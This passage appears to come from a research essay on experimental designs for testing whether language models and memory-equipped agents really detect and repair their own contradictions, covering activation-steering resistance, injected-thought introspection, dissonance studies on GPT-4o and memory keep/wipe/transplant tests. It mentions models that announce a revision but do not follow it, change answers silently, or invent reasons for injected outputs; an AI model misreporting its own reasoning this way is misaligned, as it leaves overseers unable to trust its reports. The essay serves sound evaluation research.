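One useful case is a flag that makes the assistant's task harder to finish. The experimenter could give it a limited number of steps to complete the payment schedule and make reopening an earlier decision use up several of them. Announcing a penalty would probably be less effective, since the models Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. If training produced the flags because admissions usually score well, they should become rarer when they threaten the score. If they continue and d′ stays the same, the style explanation becomes less likely, but it isn't ruled out, because developers also reward honesty under pressure.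 Determining how much that reward contributed would require access to the training records.

If the assistant stops flagging the circle, it may still have noticed it and decided that mentioning it wasn't worth the steps. Asking for the three comparisons again would show whether it had changed one of them without saying so.

Unfamiliar kinds of conflict are also useful because models see plenty of corrected arithmetic in training, but few examples of someone noticing that their preferences among invented minerals are circular, or that their budget contradicts a value they stated twenty turns earlier. A model that has learned only to imitate how people admit mistakes should either miss these conflicts or flag consistent conversations just as often, which would put d′ near zero. A d′ well above zero would mean that the model can detect the conflicts, but given Tsui's result, training could still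 have contributed to its habit of looking for them.

The confound is smaller in models with little training in self-correction. In a Tulu 3 fine-tuning mixture that Tsui examined, 95% of the examples contained at most one correction word. Fine-tuning a base model on that mixture would give an assistant that follows instructions but has seen few admissions of error since pretraining. Base models already reflect on errors occasionally, so the experimenter should also measure the base model's flagging rate.

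The most informative pattern would be a link between the flag and which preference the assistant revises. The experimenter can test for this by varying the facts about the charities, as in the proposed reruns of the April conversation. Suppose each preference comes with a reason, and a document undermines one of the three reasons, chosen at random. An assistant that had only learned to apologise for contradictions would drop the unsupported preference about a third of the time. If the assistant flags the circle and drops the unsupported preference in 80 conversations out of 100, it has used the content of the conflict to decide what to give up. A control without the circle is still necessary, because the document alone might have changed that preference even if the assistant hadn't noticed the contradiction.

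## Testing whether the model's own correction does the work

An assistant that points out its circular preferences and says it is dropping its preference for C over A might have chosen A anyway. Comparing conversations with and without a correction gives weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, a model may correct itself mostly on easy conflicts that it would have resolved without saying anything. To test whether the correction affects the choice, the experimenter has to alter or remove it and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

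### Pushing a model off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They studied a model that goes off topic while answering a question and then returns to it. This involves no conflict between preferences, but most of the experiment's controls would also work for the charity assistant.

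The experiment uses activation steering. For each token it processes, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Steering adds another list of numbers to the residual stream at one layer while the model writes. If the added numbers resemble those the model normally produces for text about cooking, the model tends to write about cooking.

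To find lists of numbers with a recognisable meaning, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

a ≈ Σ f_k d_k

Here a is the activations at one token, d_k is direction k, and f_k is how strongly that direction is present, which is zero for nearly all of them. Each k is a latent, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it. Steering with latent k at strength b changes the activations to

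a + b · d_k

and ablating the latent, which means removing its contribution, changes them to a − f_k d_k.

McKenzie and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They asked a model one of 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet.
2. They picked a latent at random from those with a concrete subject, leaving out the 100 that were most active in normal answers to that question.
3. They set the strength for each latent so that the model's first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Weaker steering has little effect, and much stronger steering produces gibberish.
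4. They applied the steering to every token until the answer ended.
5. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each answer wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt.

In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it toward the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

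Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and did better than on its first attempt. McKenzie and colleagues call this recovery endogenous steering resistance. Four smaller models did it less than 1% of the time, and the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from size, architecture or training.

Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials across several models, so the restarts are a response to steering rather than a verbal habit on such questions. Steering with directions taken from Wikipedia articles instead of a sparse autoencoder gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the recoveries don't depend on the autoencoder.

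These rates cover only recoveries the model announced. McKenzie and colleagues also tried an AI judge that looked for gradual, unannounced recoveries, but when a person rated the answers the judge had scored 8 or more out of 10, they averaged only 3.3. The researchers didn't use that judge in their results, so nobody knows how often the models recovered silently.

### What sets off a restart

A restart could have two causes. The network might detect that something is wrong with its activations, or the model might read what it has written and continue as a writer would after noticing a mistake. To test whether the text alone is enough, McKenzie and colleagues placed the openings of steered, off-topic answers at the start of Llama's reply to the same question, then let the model continue without steering.

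| Length of the off-topic opening | Answers | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

About 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When the model answered the same questions under steering, it restarted only 2–3% of the time, and about half of those restarts helped. So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and the experiment gives no reason to think the model monitors its activations for disturbances. Steering seems mainly to make the correction worse.

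The finding that the unsteered model restarts *more* often is less certain. McKenzie and colleagues needed long off-topic openings, so they had to leave out questions on which the steered model corrected itself early. This lowers the steered model's rate in the comparison. In the main experiment, the steered model's rate was 7.4%, about the same as the lowest figure in the table.

A model that finds a conflict by rereading its output has still detected it, so none of this is evidence against deliberate self-repair. But the control is a reason not to treat the word "wait" in a model's output as evidence that the model detected a conflict internally.

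### What keeps the answer on topic afterwards

The steering continues after the restart, so something must keep the answer on topic. This too may have a simple explanation, which is that language models tend to stay on the topic of the most recent text. A few sentences about probability make further sentences about it more likely, whether or not the model wrote the first ones.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes in which Llama had recovered. They compared the model's own text after its correction with two new steered continuations, and scored all three for relevance to the question.

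| What came before the scored text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage, written without steering and as long as the post-correction text | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rest, and say they can't yet distinguish them. Corrective wording may influence the following text more than ordinary on-topic wording does, the act of correcting may engage other parts of the network, or the model may use the disturbance itself as information about what to suppress.

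Selection could also explain some of the gap between the 54.5 and the other two scores. Under the paper's definition, an answer shows steering resistance only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. If all 447 episodes met that definition, the 54.5 comes from corrections that had already succeeded, while the other two scores come from fresh continuations that could go well or badly. A fairer comparison would keep the corrective sentence, discard everything after it, and average the scores of several new steered continuations. That would also show how much the sentence contributes apart from the good text that happened to follow it.

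### Removing the latents that accompany corrections

An experimenter can change the computation that leads to a correction instead of changing the text. McKenzie and colleagues took Llama's normal answers to the 38 questions, then shuffled them so that each answer followed the wrong question. They found 26 latents whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs, and ablated all of them while the model answered under steering.

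| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with the 26 latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Ablating the chosen latents removed a quarter of the restarts. The random latents were matched for how often and how strongly they activate, so the drop doesn't come from ablating active latents in general. First attempts were about as good in all three conditions. The chosen latents therefore help cause restarts, although most restarts happened without them.

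McKenzie and colleagues originally called these latents an off-topic detector, but dropped the name because about half of them were no more active, or were even less active, on off-topic text. Several of the labels concern matters like document formatting. Ablating only the latents that were more active on off-topic text reduced restarts, but so did ablating only the others, which we wouldn't expect if the latents were simply a detector.

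When the ablation was repeated on 20 new questions, successful restarts fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of 12 answers versus 9, which could easily be chance. The evidence from the original questions is much stronger.

Ablation can also understate what a component does, because later parts of a network can silently compensate when researchers disable a layer. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this "Hydra effect" from steering resistance. The 2023 paper that named the effect calls it "emergent self-repair", but it involves no conflict between commitments, and the model doesn't revise anything. If later layers made up for some of the lost latents, the 26 latents may normally account for more than a quarter of the restarts.

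### More attempts without more success

A model can learn to write corrections without getting better at fixing its mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which seldom restarts an answer, on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each example went off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. One starts to explain how to add two fractions, drifts into Roman aqueducts, and comes back. They trained the model only on the admission and the proper answer, so that it wouldn't learn to drift.

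The more of these examples the training contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Telling the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a similar effect. Its restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the success rate per restart stayed about the same.

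Both interventions produced more good final answers, but only because the models tried more often. An experimenter who counted only restarts would wrongly conclude that the models had become much better at correcting themselves. Experimenters therefore need to measure the number of attempts and the success of each attempt separately.

McKenzie and colleagues warn against concluding that training can't teach a model to correct itself effectively. They tried one recipe on one small model and never trained it under steering. Steering also continues while the model corrects itself, which may limit how good any corrected answer can be. In Tsui's experiment, fine-tuning without steering made a model of the same size much more likely to reach the right answer after an error.

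### Changing the state behind a statement

Visible text was enough to produce Llama's restarts, but other statements that models make about their own output can depend on their internal states. Lindsey tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a Claude model while it was running. When asked whether it detected an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection.

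Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-correction. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he added the concept of the filled-in word to the model's activations from before the reply, the model became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding the matching one after the reply, had no comparable effect.

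The visible conversation was the same in all of these conditions, so the difference must come from the model's internal state. This is good evidence that whether a model disowns its output depends partly on what it was computing earlier. But the ability is limited: Lindsey stresses that it usually fails, and disowning a single word doesn't require the model to weigh one commitment against another.

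A model may notice that something is unusual without knowing what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the injected-thought results in two large open models and argues that the models detect an injection without reliably identifying its content. Wrong guesses, often "apple", came earlier in the reply than correct identifications. An assistant with only this kind of awareness might sense that its charity rankings were odd, but it would still have to reread them to find which ones clashed.

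This awareness seems to come from DPO. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive training stages, scoring each by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false reports. The score was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO. When the researchers ran DPO themselves on the fine-tuned checkpoint, the score was +14.4, but only +0.6 with shuffled preference data. The ability still appeared when they left out any one subject area from the preference data.

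So preference training seems to produce some self-monitoring as a side effect. In Dretske's terms, the training is then a structuring cause of that ability, but the model's noticing a particular conflict could still trigger a repair.

### Varying whether the model chose its act

Another kind of intervention keeps the model's act much the same but changes whether the model appears to have chosen it. The idea comes from induced-compliance experiments in psychology, in which people write an essay against their own opinion and afterwards often move toward the essay's position. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the conflict between what they think and what they did is uncomfortable, and changing their opinion removes the conflict. The theory predicts a larger change when people believe they chose to write the essay, because they can't explain it as following orders.

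In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o. Their main study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. In half the conversations, they told it which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that they needed more essays of one kind, which steered it to the essay they wanted. They then told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin by rating him on four questions.

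The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean, where higher is more favourable.

| Essay | Ordered | "Chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved strongly toward the essay's position in both columns, and further when it had supposedly chosen which essay to write. With each effect measured against the neutral essay in the same column, choice added 0.29 standard deviations to the effect of the favourable essay and 0.27 to the effect of the hostile one. To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when given a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of the essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for Claude's ratings barely changed the result.

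However, about three quarters of the movement occurred without any choice. The gap between the favourable and hostile essays was 2.32 standard deviations when GPT-4o "chose" the essay and 1.76 when Lehr and colleagues ordered it. They accept that this 1.76 may be a context window effect, their term for favourable text leading to more favourable text. The same explanation accounted for half of Llama's recovery.

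The two essays moved the ratings by fairly similar amounts, which also fits dissonance poorly. Unless GPT-4o's usual view of Putin was exactly neutral, one of the essays was on the same side as that view, so it should have caused less conflict and therefore less change.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o's ratings shift only when it writes the essay itself. They repeated the first, smaller study by Lehr and colleagues, which had no ordered condition. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user pasted it in. The ratings shifted toward the essay either way, in the chat interface, through the API, and when a single message contained the whole exchange. So the ratings can shift without the model reconciling its views with its own conduct.

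Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between chosen and ordered essays, so their experiments don't rule out the extra effect of choice. They respond to it with a more general argument that everything in a conversation can affect what a model writes next, and that small changes in wording often have large effects that nobody would explain by a sense of self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as human, since they had written only that it mimics dissonance, and they offer new data against the critics' evidence.

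Two more controls would help explain the choice effect. The experimenter could keep the phrase "freely choose" but apply it to something irrelevant, such as the essay's title. If the ratings still moved further, the phrase alone would be responsible. The experimenter could also tell the model that a different assistant had chosen the topic and written the same essay. The effect should depend on who made the choice only if the model is reconciling its views with its own conduct.

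### Imitation of human consistency

Even if the choice effect passed both controls, the model might be imitating people. Its training text includes decades of psychology papers on dissonance and many accounts of people who talked themselves into something. A model that has learned how people's opinions usually develop could predict that someone who has just volunteered to defend Putin will now speak better of him. It could then produce the expected pattern without having any conflict of its own to resolve. Lehr and colleagues think "emergent mimicry" is the most likely explanation.

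Recent evidence about people makes this more plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a study in which students at many laboratories wrote essays in favour of a tuition increase. Their attitudes changed more than those of students who wrote a neutral essay, but being given a choice made no difference. GPT-4o's behaviour was therefore closer to the textbook account than the students' was, as we would expect if it had learned the effect from text about people. The inference isn't strong, because laboratory conditions may explain why choice made no difference.

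A simulation study by Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, shows how little we can infer about the cause of the behaviour from the behaviour alone. They built simulated participants from the language model Gemma 2 and put them through three classic experiments. In one, a participant spends half an hour turning pegs and then accepts $5 to tell the next person that the task was enjoyable.

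One kind of participant answered with no added procedure. The others worked through a fixed series of questions based on a theory of attitude change. In the dissonance version, the participant listed its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, looked for a contradiction and judged whether it mattered. It then proposed three ways to resolve the contradiction, picked one, and stored the decision as a thought that could guide later behaviour. This is close to deliberate self-repair, but the researchers wrote every step. In the version based on self-perception theory, the participant only inferred its attitudes from what it had done, without looking for a conflict.

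Both versions reproduced the human results in all three experiments, as did a third version based on threats to a person's self-image. The unscripted participants showed no attitude change in any experiment. A shift toward one's own past conduct therefore can't show that anything detected a conflict, because a procedure with no step for detecting conflict produces the same shift.

The null result for unscripted Gemma 2 doesn't show that Lehr and colleagues were wrong to report large shifts in GPT-4o, because the model, the task and the invented personalities all differed. Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the simulations by hand until they behaved as the theories predict. In early versions, for example, every participant waited in a café before the experiment, which created unwanted conflicts for some of the personalities. Their success shows that the scripts can produce the human pattern,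 but it is little evidence of how readily they do so.

To tell imitation from self-repair, an experimenter needs a case where they lead to different choices. People often defend a decision because it was theirs. Suppose the charity assistant "freely chooses" to recommend C over A, and a document then undermines the only reason for that ranking. An assistant imitating the human pattern should hold on to C over A more firmly than if the experimenter had ordered the recommendation, while one repairing its circular preferences on their merits should give up C over A in both cases.

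### Block, supply or replace

The controls in these experiments combine into a general recipe. Suppose the assistant is drafting the payment schedule when it writes that its rankings form a circle and that it will drop C over A. The experimenter saves the conversation up to that point and creates four versions of what comes next, using the same checkpoint and no memory between conversations:

1. Keep the assistant's correction, discard everything after it, and let the assistant continue.
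2. Block the correction. The assistant continues from just before it, and the experimenter redraws any passage that corrects the rankings.
3. Supply a correction from outside that reaches the same decision in another model's words, placed in the assistant's reply.
4. Replace the correction with an equally long passage about the charities that reaches no decision.

The experimenter draws many new samples of every version, including the first, because the continuation that prompted the experiment may have gone unusually well. Each conversation ends with a choice between A and C, presented in both orders, and the outcome is how often the assistant picks A.

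| Own correction | Blocked | Supplied | Neutral text | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The assistant would have chosen A anyway |
| High | Low | High | High | Any further text about the charities is enough |
| High | Low | High | Low | The stated decision does the work, whoever wrote it |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The decision works only in the assistant's own words, or together with the state that produced them |
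| Low | Low | Low | Low | The assistant announced a revision and didn't follow it |

The third and fourth rows are compatible with self-repair because the assistant's correction changed what it did next in both. In the third row, though, the assistant might follow any decision that appeared in its reply. A fifth version can test this by inserting a correction that drops A over B, like the edited remark in the donation budget example. If the assistant then ranks B first, the inserted text determines the ranking. We would still need to learn why the assistant wrote its original decision, which we could test by varying the facts about the charities, as in the earlier tests.

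Large effects take few conversations to detect. If the assistant picks A 85% of the time after its own correction and 50% after the neutral text, about 27 conversations per version are enough by the usual standards for significance and power. Telling 85% from 80%, which might be the difference between its own correction and a supplied one, takes about 900 per version.

Blocking is the hardest version to run well. Banning the word "wait" isn't enough, because the assistant can write "on reflection" instead. Someone has to judge each passage by its meaning. Heavy redrawing also leaves unusual text, which could itself affect the later choice, though this is less of a concern if the blocked and neutral versions give similar results.

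Removing the correction may also fail to remove the decision behind it. The assistant could have chosen A while reading the request, before it wrote anything about a circle, and the activations from that stage remain when the experimenter removes the sentence. A high result in the blocked version would then make the correction look irrelevant to the choice, even though it reported a real decision. With an open model, the experimenter can test for this by ablating latents that are active just before corrections, with random latents as a control. With a closed model, only the developer can tell the two cases apart.

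## Testing whether repairs persist in agents with memory

Suppose the assistant flags its circular preferences, drops its preference for C over A, and finishes the payment schedule. If the circular preferences return in the next conversation, the fix applied only to that task. If the assistant recorded its decision and its later choices depend on that record, the fix is a candidate for self-generated coherence.

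*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) defines autonomous self-correction as recognising errors and contradictions without outside prompting, explaining them, and revising the output in a way that lasts. In one example, a user's stored notes record favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs destroy red blood cells. The user reports a urinary infection, and the model suggests aspirin. After the user objects, the model withdraws that answer but suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries the same kind of warning, so it has not adopted the constraint behind the objection.

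Natangelo's definition is too loose in two places. It includes repairs that follow a user's explicit correction, which fail the condition that nobody told the system to check. It also requires repairs to persist only across later turns, but within one conversation a system without memory can maintain a correction because it can still read the earlier text, so the test needs new sessions.

Natangelo doubts that current systems can pass, because what developers call memory is mostly text that software puts back into the prompt. But a revision stored that way can still control what the agent does later.

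### Where an agent could store a repair

An agent may keep a running summary of its work as well as notes such as "I rank A above C". It may also be able to edit a description of its own values and habits, which the software loads into every session.

A single agent can have several of these stores. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, in which a model can write to a user profile, a memory file and a set of reusable instructions called skills. An experimenter who clears only the memory file could leave the repair in a skill.

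Some agents also store lessons as weights. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's failures into small add-on sets of weights, partly because lessons kept as text may not reliably influence later behaviour. Deleting all the agent's notes would leave those lessons in place, so the experimenter has to remove the add-ons too.

### Keep, wipe and transplant

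The test compares new sessions in which the agent has its memory, has lost it, or has received it from another copy:

1. Freeze the weights and save the agent's memory. Measure its contradictions in fresh sessions that can read the memory but not change it.
2. Give the agent ordinary work that brings its conflicting commitments together, and don't ask it to look for conflicts. Log every change to memory and what made the change.
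3. Record which conflicts the agent resolves, then save the memory again.
4. Open new sessions with no conversation history. In the *keep* condition, the agent has the memory it ended with. In the *wipe* condition, it has the memory saved in step 1.
5. For the *transplant* condition, take a second copy of the agent that spent the same period on work where the conflicts never came together. Add to its memory the notes that the first copy wrote about its revisions.
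6. Ask the same questions in every condition, with the usual controls for order and wording.

Restoring the saved memory is better than emptying it, because emptying it also erases everything the agent knew about the charities before the test.

In this invented example, the experimenter has 1,000 sets of three charities, many chosen because the assistant ranks them in a circle. The experimenter measures all the sets again to get the starting rate of circles, because sets chosen for their circles will tend to show fewer the second time. The assistant then spends a month on budgets that involve all the charities.

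| Condition | Sets ranked in a circle |
|---|---|
| Before the month's work | 30% |
| Memory kept | 10% |
| Memory wiped | 29% |
| Notes transplanted into the other copy | 11% |

The rate falls from 30% to 10% in sessions that have no access to the month's conversations, so the improvement has outlasted them. Wiping the memory raises the rate back to 29%. A new checkpoint therefore can't be the main cause, since it would have lowered the wiped rate as well. A copy that never noticed a conflict has a rate of 11% after receiving the notes, so the notes are enough to produce the improvement, provided that this copy was also near 30% before it received them.

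If we treat the conditions as separate samples, the 95% range is about 16 to 22 points for the difference between wiped and kept, and about −2 to 4 points for the difference between transplanted and kept, so the extra point could easily be due to chance.

A wiped rate of 12% would instead suggest a new checkpoint, a changed system prompt or a memory store the experimenter missed. A transplanted rate of 28% would suggest that the notes depend on something else in the first copy's memory. For example, the note "keep to what I decided for the spring budget" is useless to an agent with no record of that budget.

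The transplant is informative only if the second copy has memories of its own. If it had the same system prompt and received the first copy's entire memory, the model's input would be the same as in the keep condition. With frozen weights, the two rates would then match apart from sampling noise, whatever had caused the improvement. A match would show only that the agent had no hidden store.

A successful transplant also doesn't show that the assistant wrote the notes for good reasons, or that it wrote them at all. A model that follows any sentence in its memory would produce the same four numbers. Editing the transplanted note so that it drops the preference for A over B, as in the block-and-replace tests, would show whether the note determines the ranking. Identifying who made the revision requires the log from step 2.

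### What moves with a transplanted memory

No one appears to have run this full design on an agent's contradictions. The nearest real transplant is in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026). Fifty agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself, talked freely on three simulated social platforms. At set times the software copied each agent's full state, and the researchers tested the copies outside the simulation so that the questions couldn't affect the originals. The same precaution would suit the charity test.

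In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave its memory or its persona to copies of ordinary agents, and gave ordinary agents' memories or personas to copies of it. Across 105 personality measures and 20 pairs of donor and recipient, either transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward its donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. When they exchanged two agents' memories and conversation states and restarted the simulation, the agents also behaved according to the transplanted state from their next turn.

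So written memory can carry a disposition to an agent that never had the experiences behind it. The persona still kept recipients well short of their donors, so a transplant between agents with different system prompts may transfer only part of a repair, even if the notes contain all of it. All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian donor, simulated world and model. The battery measured personality, which an agent can change without becoming more consistent.

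Longer records can carry unwanted habits. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), one model took over another's session history partway through a series of tasks, and its reasoning shifted toward the earlier model's. When a 27-billion-parameter model inherited the history of a 4-billion-parameter one, the amount of verification in its reasoning fell nearly to the smaller model's level. If the experimenter transplanted whole transcripts, contradictions could fall because the copy had picked up a more careful style. Short notes reduce this risk. As a control, another copy should receive notes of the same length from an agent that did the same work but repaired nothing.

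### When the designer is the author of the repair

The software around a model, often called a scaffold, controls what enters memory and what the model reads from it. If the scaffold automatically reconciles conflicting entries, the repair is the work of the scaffold's designer, and the agent may never have detected a conflict.

Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, added a layer that updates an agent's memory by fixed rules and then checks what the memory contains. They compared the memory with the correct state at 105 points in a series of four conversations. With the layer, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.488 to 1.000 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.414 to 1.000 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The models themselves were unchanged. The layer also received each update in a trusted, structured form, so it never had to interpret what the user meant.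 In a keep, wipe and transplant test on conflicts of this kind, such an agent could appear to repair itself.

A scaffold can also be the reason an agent follows earlier corrections. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections and the agent's failed tool calls into rules, then inserts each rule at the decisions where it applies. Agents using this system complied with earlier corrections 95% of the time on the paper's benchmark, compared with 12–15% for systems that store facts and 34–49% for others that store procedures. The lasting change in behaviour is real, but much of it comes from the software that wrote the rules and controlled when they appeared.

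The harder case is a scaffold that uses a language model to tidy the memory. Hermes-Agent, for instance, has a background curator that by default rewrites entries in the profile and memory. Suppose a curator runs on the assistant's own model and is told to merge conflicting entries. The model decides which preference to drop, so the revision is partly its own. But the designer told it to look for conflicts, so the revision fails the condition that nobody asked for it.

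To separate the contributions, the experimenter can switch automatic reconciliation and the agent's own writing on and off independently. These rates are again invented.

| | Agent cannot write to memory | Agent can write to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reconciliation off | 30% | 14% |
| Automatic reconciliation on | 12% | 10% |

The agent alone removes 16 points of contradiction, and the scaffold alone removes 18. With both switched on, the 10% contradiction rate is weak evidence of what either one contributes. Only the upper right cell is good evidence of self-repair, so the main test should run with reconciliation off.

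Some products don't let users turn off the scaffold's automatic memory consolidation. In those products, the experimenter can place conflicting entries directly in an idle agent's memory and wait. If the entries are reconciled before any session has read them, the scaffold reconciled them.

Retrieval can also hide a conflict. If the software always returns the newest note about a charity, the assistant may behave consistently even though the old ranking is still stored. The log should therefore include both what the software stored and what it retrieved for each answer.

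### Restoring an old self-description

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when someone restores its original self-description. Tallam edited GPT-4.1 mini's self-description, replacing instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty with instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent then went through repeated interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which interactions to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place. A larger model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch with incomplete information.

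| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Accumulated | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that survived is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

so about two thirds of the decisive style remained. Restoring one visible file is clearly no substitute for wiping the memory. The cause is less clear, because the stored interactions recorded what users wanted, and the agent may simply have gone on serving those wishes.

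The persistence also made the agent less coherent. Its behaviour had matched its self-description in every other condition, but the match fell to 3.6 when the description was restored and the old memory was kept. A lasting change is therefore evidence of repair only if contradictions also decrease.

Tallam then ran a pilot on two small models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks. It measured how far each reply's meaning moved from that of a control reply, without using a judge. After the restoration, an average of 78% of the movement remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Haiku. But here the memory was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to decisiveness, and almost any added text might move the replies. GPT-4o mini's replies after the restoration averaged 575 characters, compared with 1,580 for the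 control, perhaps because it was copying the short answers in the memory.

Tallam accepts that the pilot can't show that memory carried the old behaviour, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. But even that condition would almost automatically match the control, since the model would be reading the same text. Tallam plans to add unrelated filler of the same length as the memory. The charity test needs this filler too, because wiping the notes shortens the context, which might itself change the assistant's choices.

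### Agents that may revise their own values

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to letting an agent revise its commitments. It placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where each needed water to survive. Every agent had a fixed original profile, listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile that it could edit. Each agent rated the importance of its memories and reflected whenever the total for new ones was high enough. It then saw both profiles and some of its important memories, and decided whether to revise the current one.

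Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of them (24%) concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale, a trader who completed no trades in one run, revised his profile five times. He came to distinguish real searching from what he called "search-theater", and described himself as capable of self-deception.

The study's design weakens the impression that these entries show an agent noticing a conflict between its conduct and its self-image. The reflection prompt asked each agent to compare two versions of itself and decide whether it had changed, which is close to asking it to look for such a conflict. The desert story may also have encouraged moral language. In a separate study, agents with ruthless personas added a few boundaries that protected others, but Ng and colleagues note that post-training could have led them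 to do so. The researchers haven't yet run a control without personas, which would help test that explanation.

The designer's choice of reflection threshold also influenced how often the agents revised themselves. In the same study, with 25 agents at each threshold, only eight of the 75 revised their profiles: five at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest.

Most importantly, Ng and colleagues measured changes to text and didn't test whether the new boundaries changed how agents later acted. Their simulation would allow such a test, because it records every action and doesn't force agents to respect their boundaries. An experimenter could restart an agent from the same saved moment many times, half with its revised profile and half with the profile from just before the revision, and count how often its actions break the new boundary. If an agent whose new boundary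 is to stop rationalising inaction waits equally often with both profiles, the revision changed its profile without changing that behaviour.

### Corrections that come undone

A repair that survives one new session may not survive the tenth. In many agents, a model produces each summary from the one before:

p_t = f(p_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where p is the summary, a the agent's last action and o what it now observes. Every rewrite is another chance to lose a correction.

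*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traced this in an agent working through a text-based science task. The agent's summary placed it in the bathroom and said that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. Its observations correctly reported that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. One update corrected the location but kept the mistake about the pot. Later, the summary gave the wrong location again. The false claim about the pot stayed in the summary despite repeated observations that the pot was empty, then became vague, and finally disappeared without being corrected.

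Choi and colleagues call the survival of errors already present in memory "self-consistency bias". The name fits because successive summaries agree with one another but remain wrong. Their evidence is a single trajectory chosen afterwards, so it shows that corrections can be reversed but not how often this happens. The claims in memory were also about the world, so an observation could settle them.

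The charity test should still borrow their distinction between correcting a claim, losing a correction and leaving the matter out. If the assistant's summary stops mentioning C over A, the preference may come back as soon as someone asks for a ranking. The experimenter should also measure contradictions after several rewrites. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of losing the repair, independently of the others, the chance that it lasted through 20 would be

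0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so a test after the first rewrite would make the repair look far more durable than it was.

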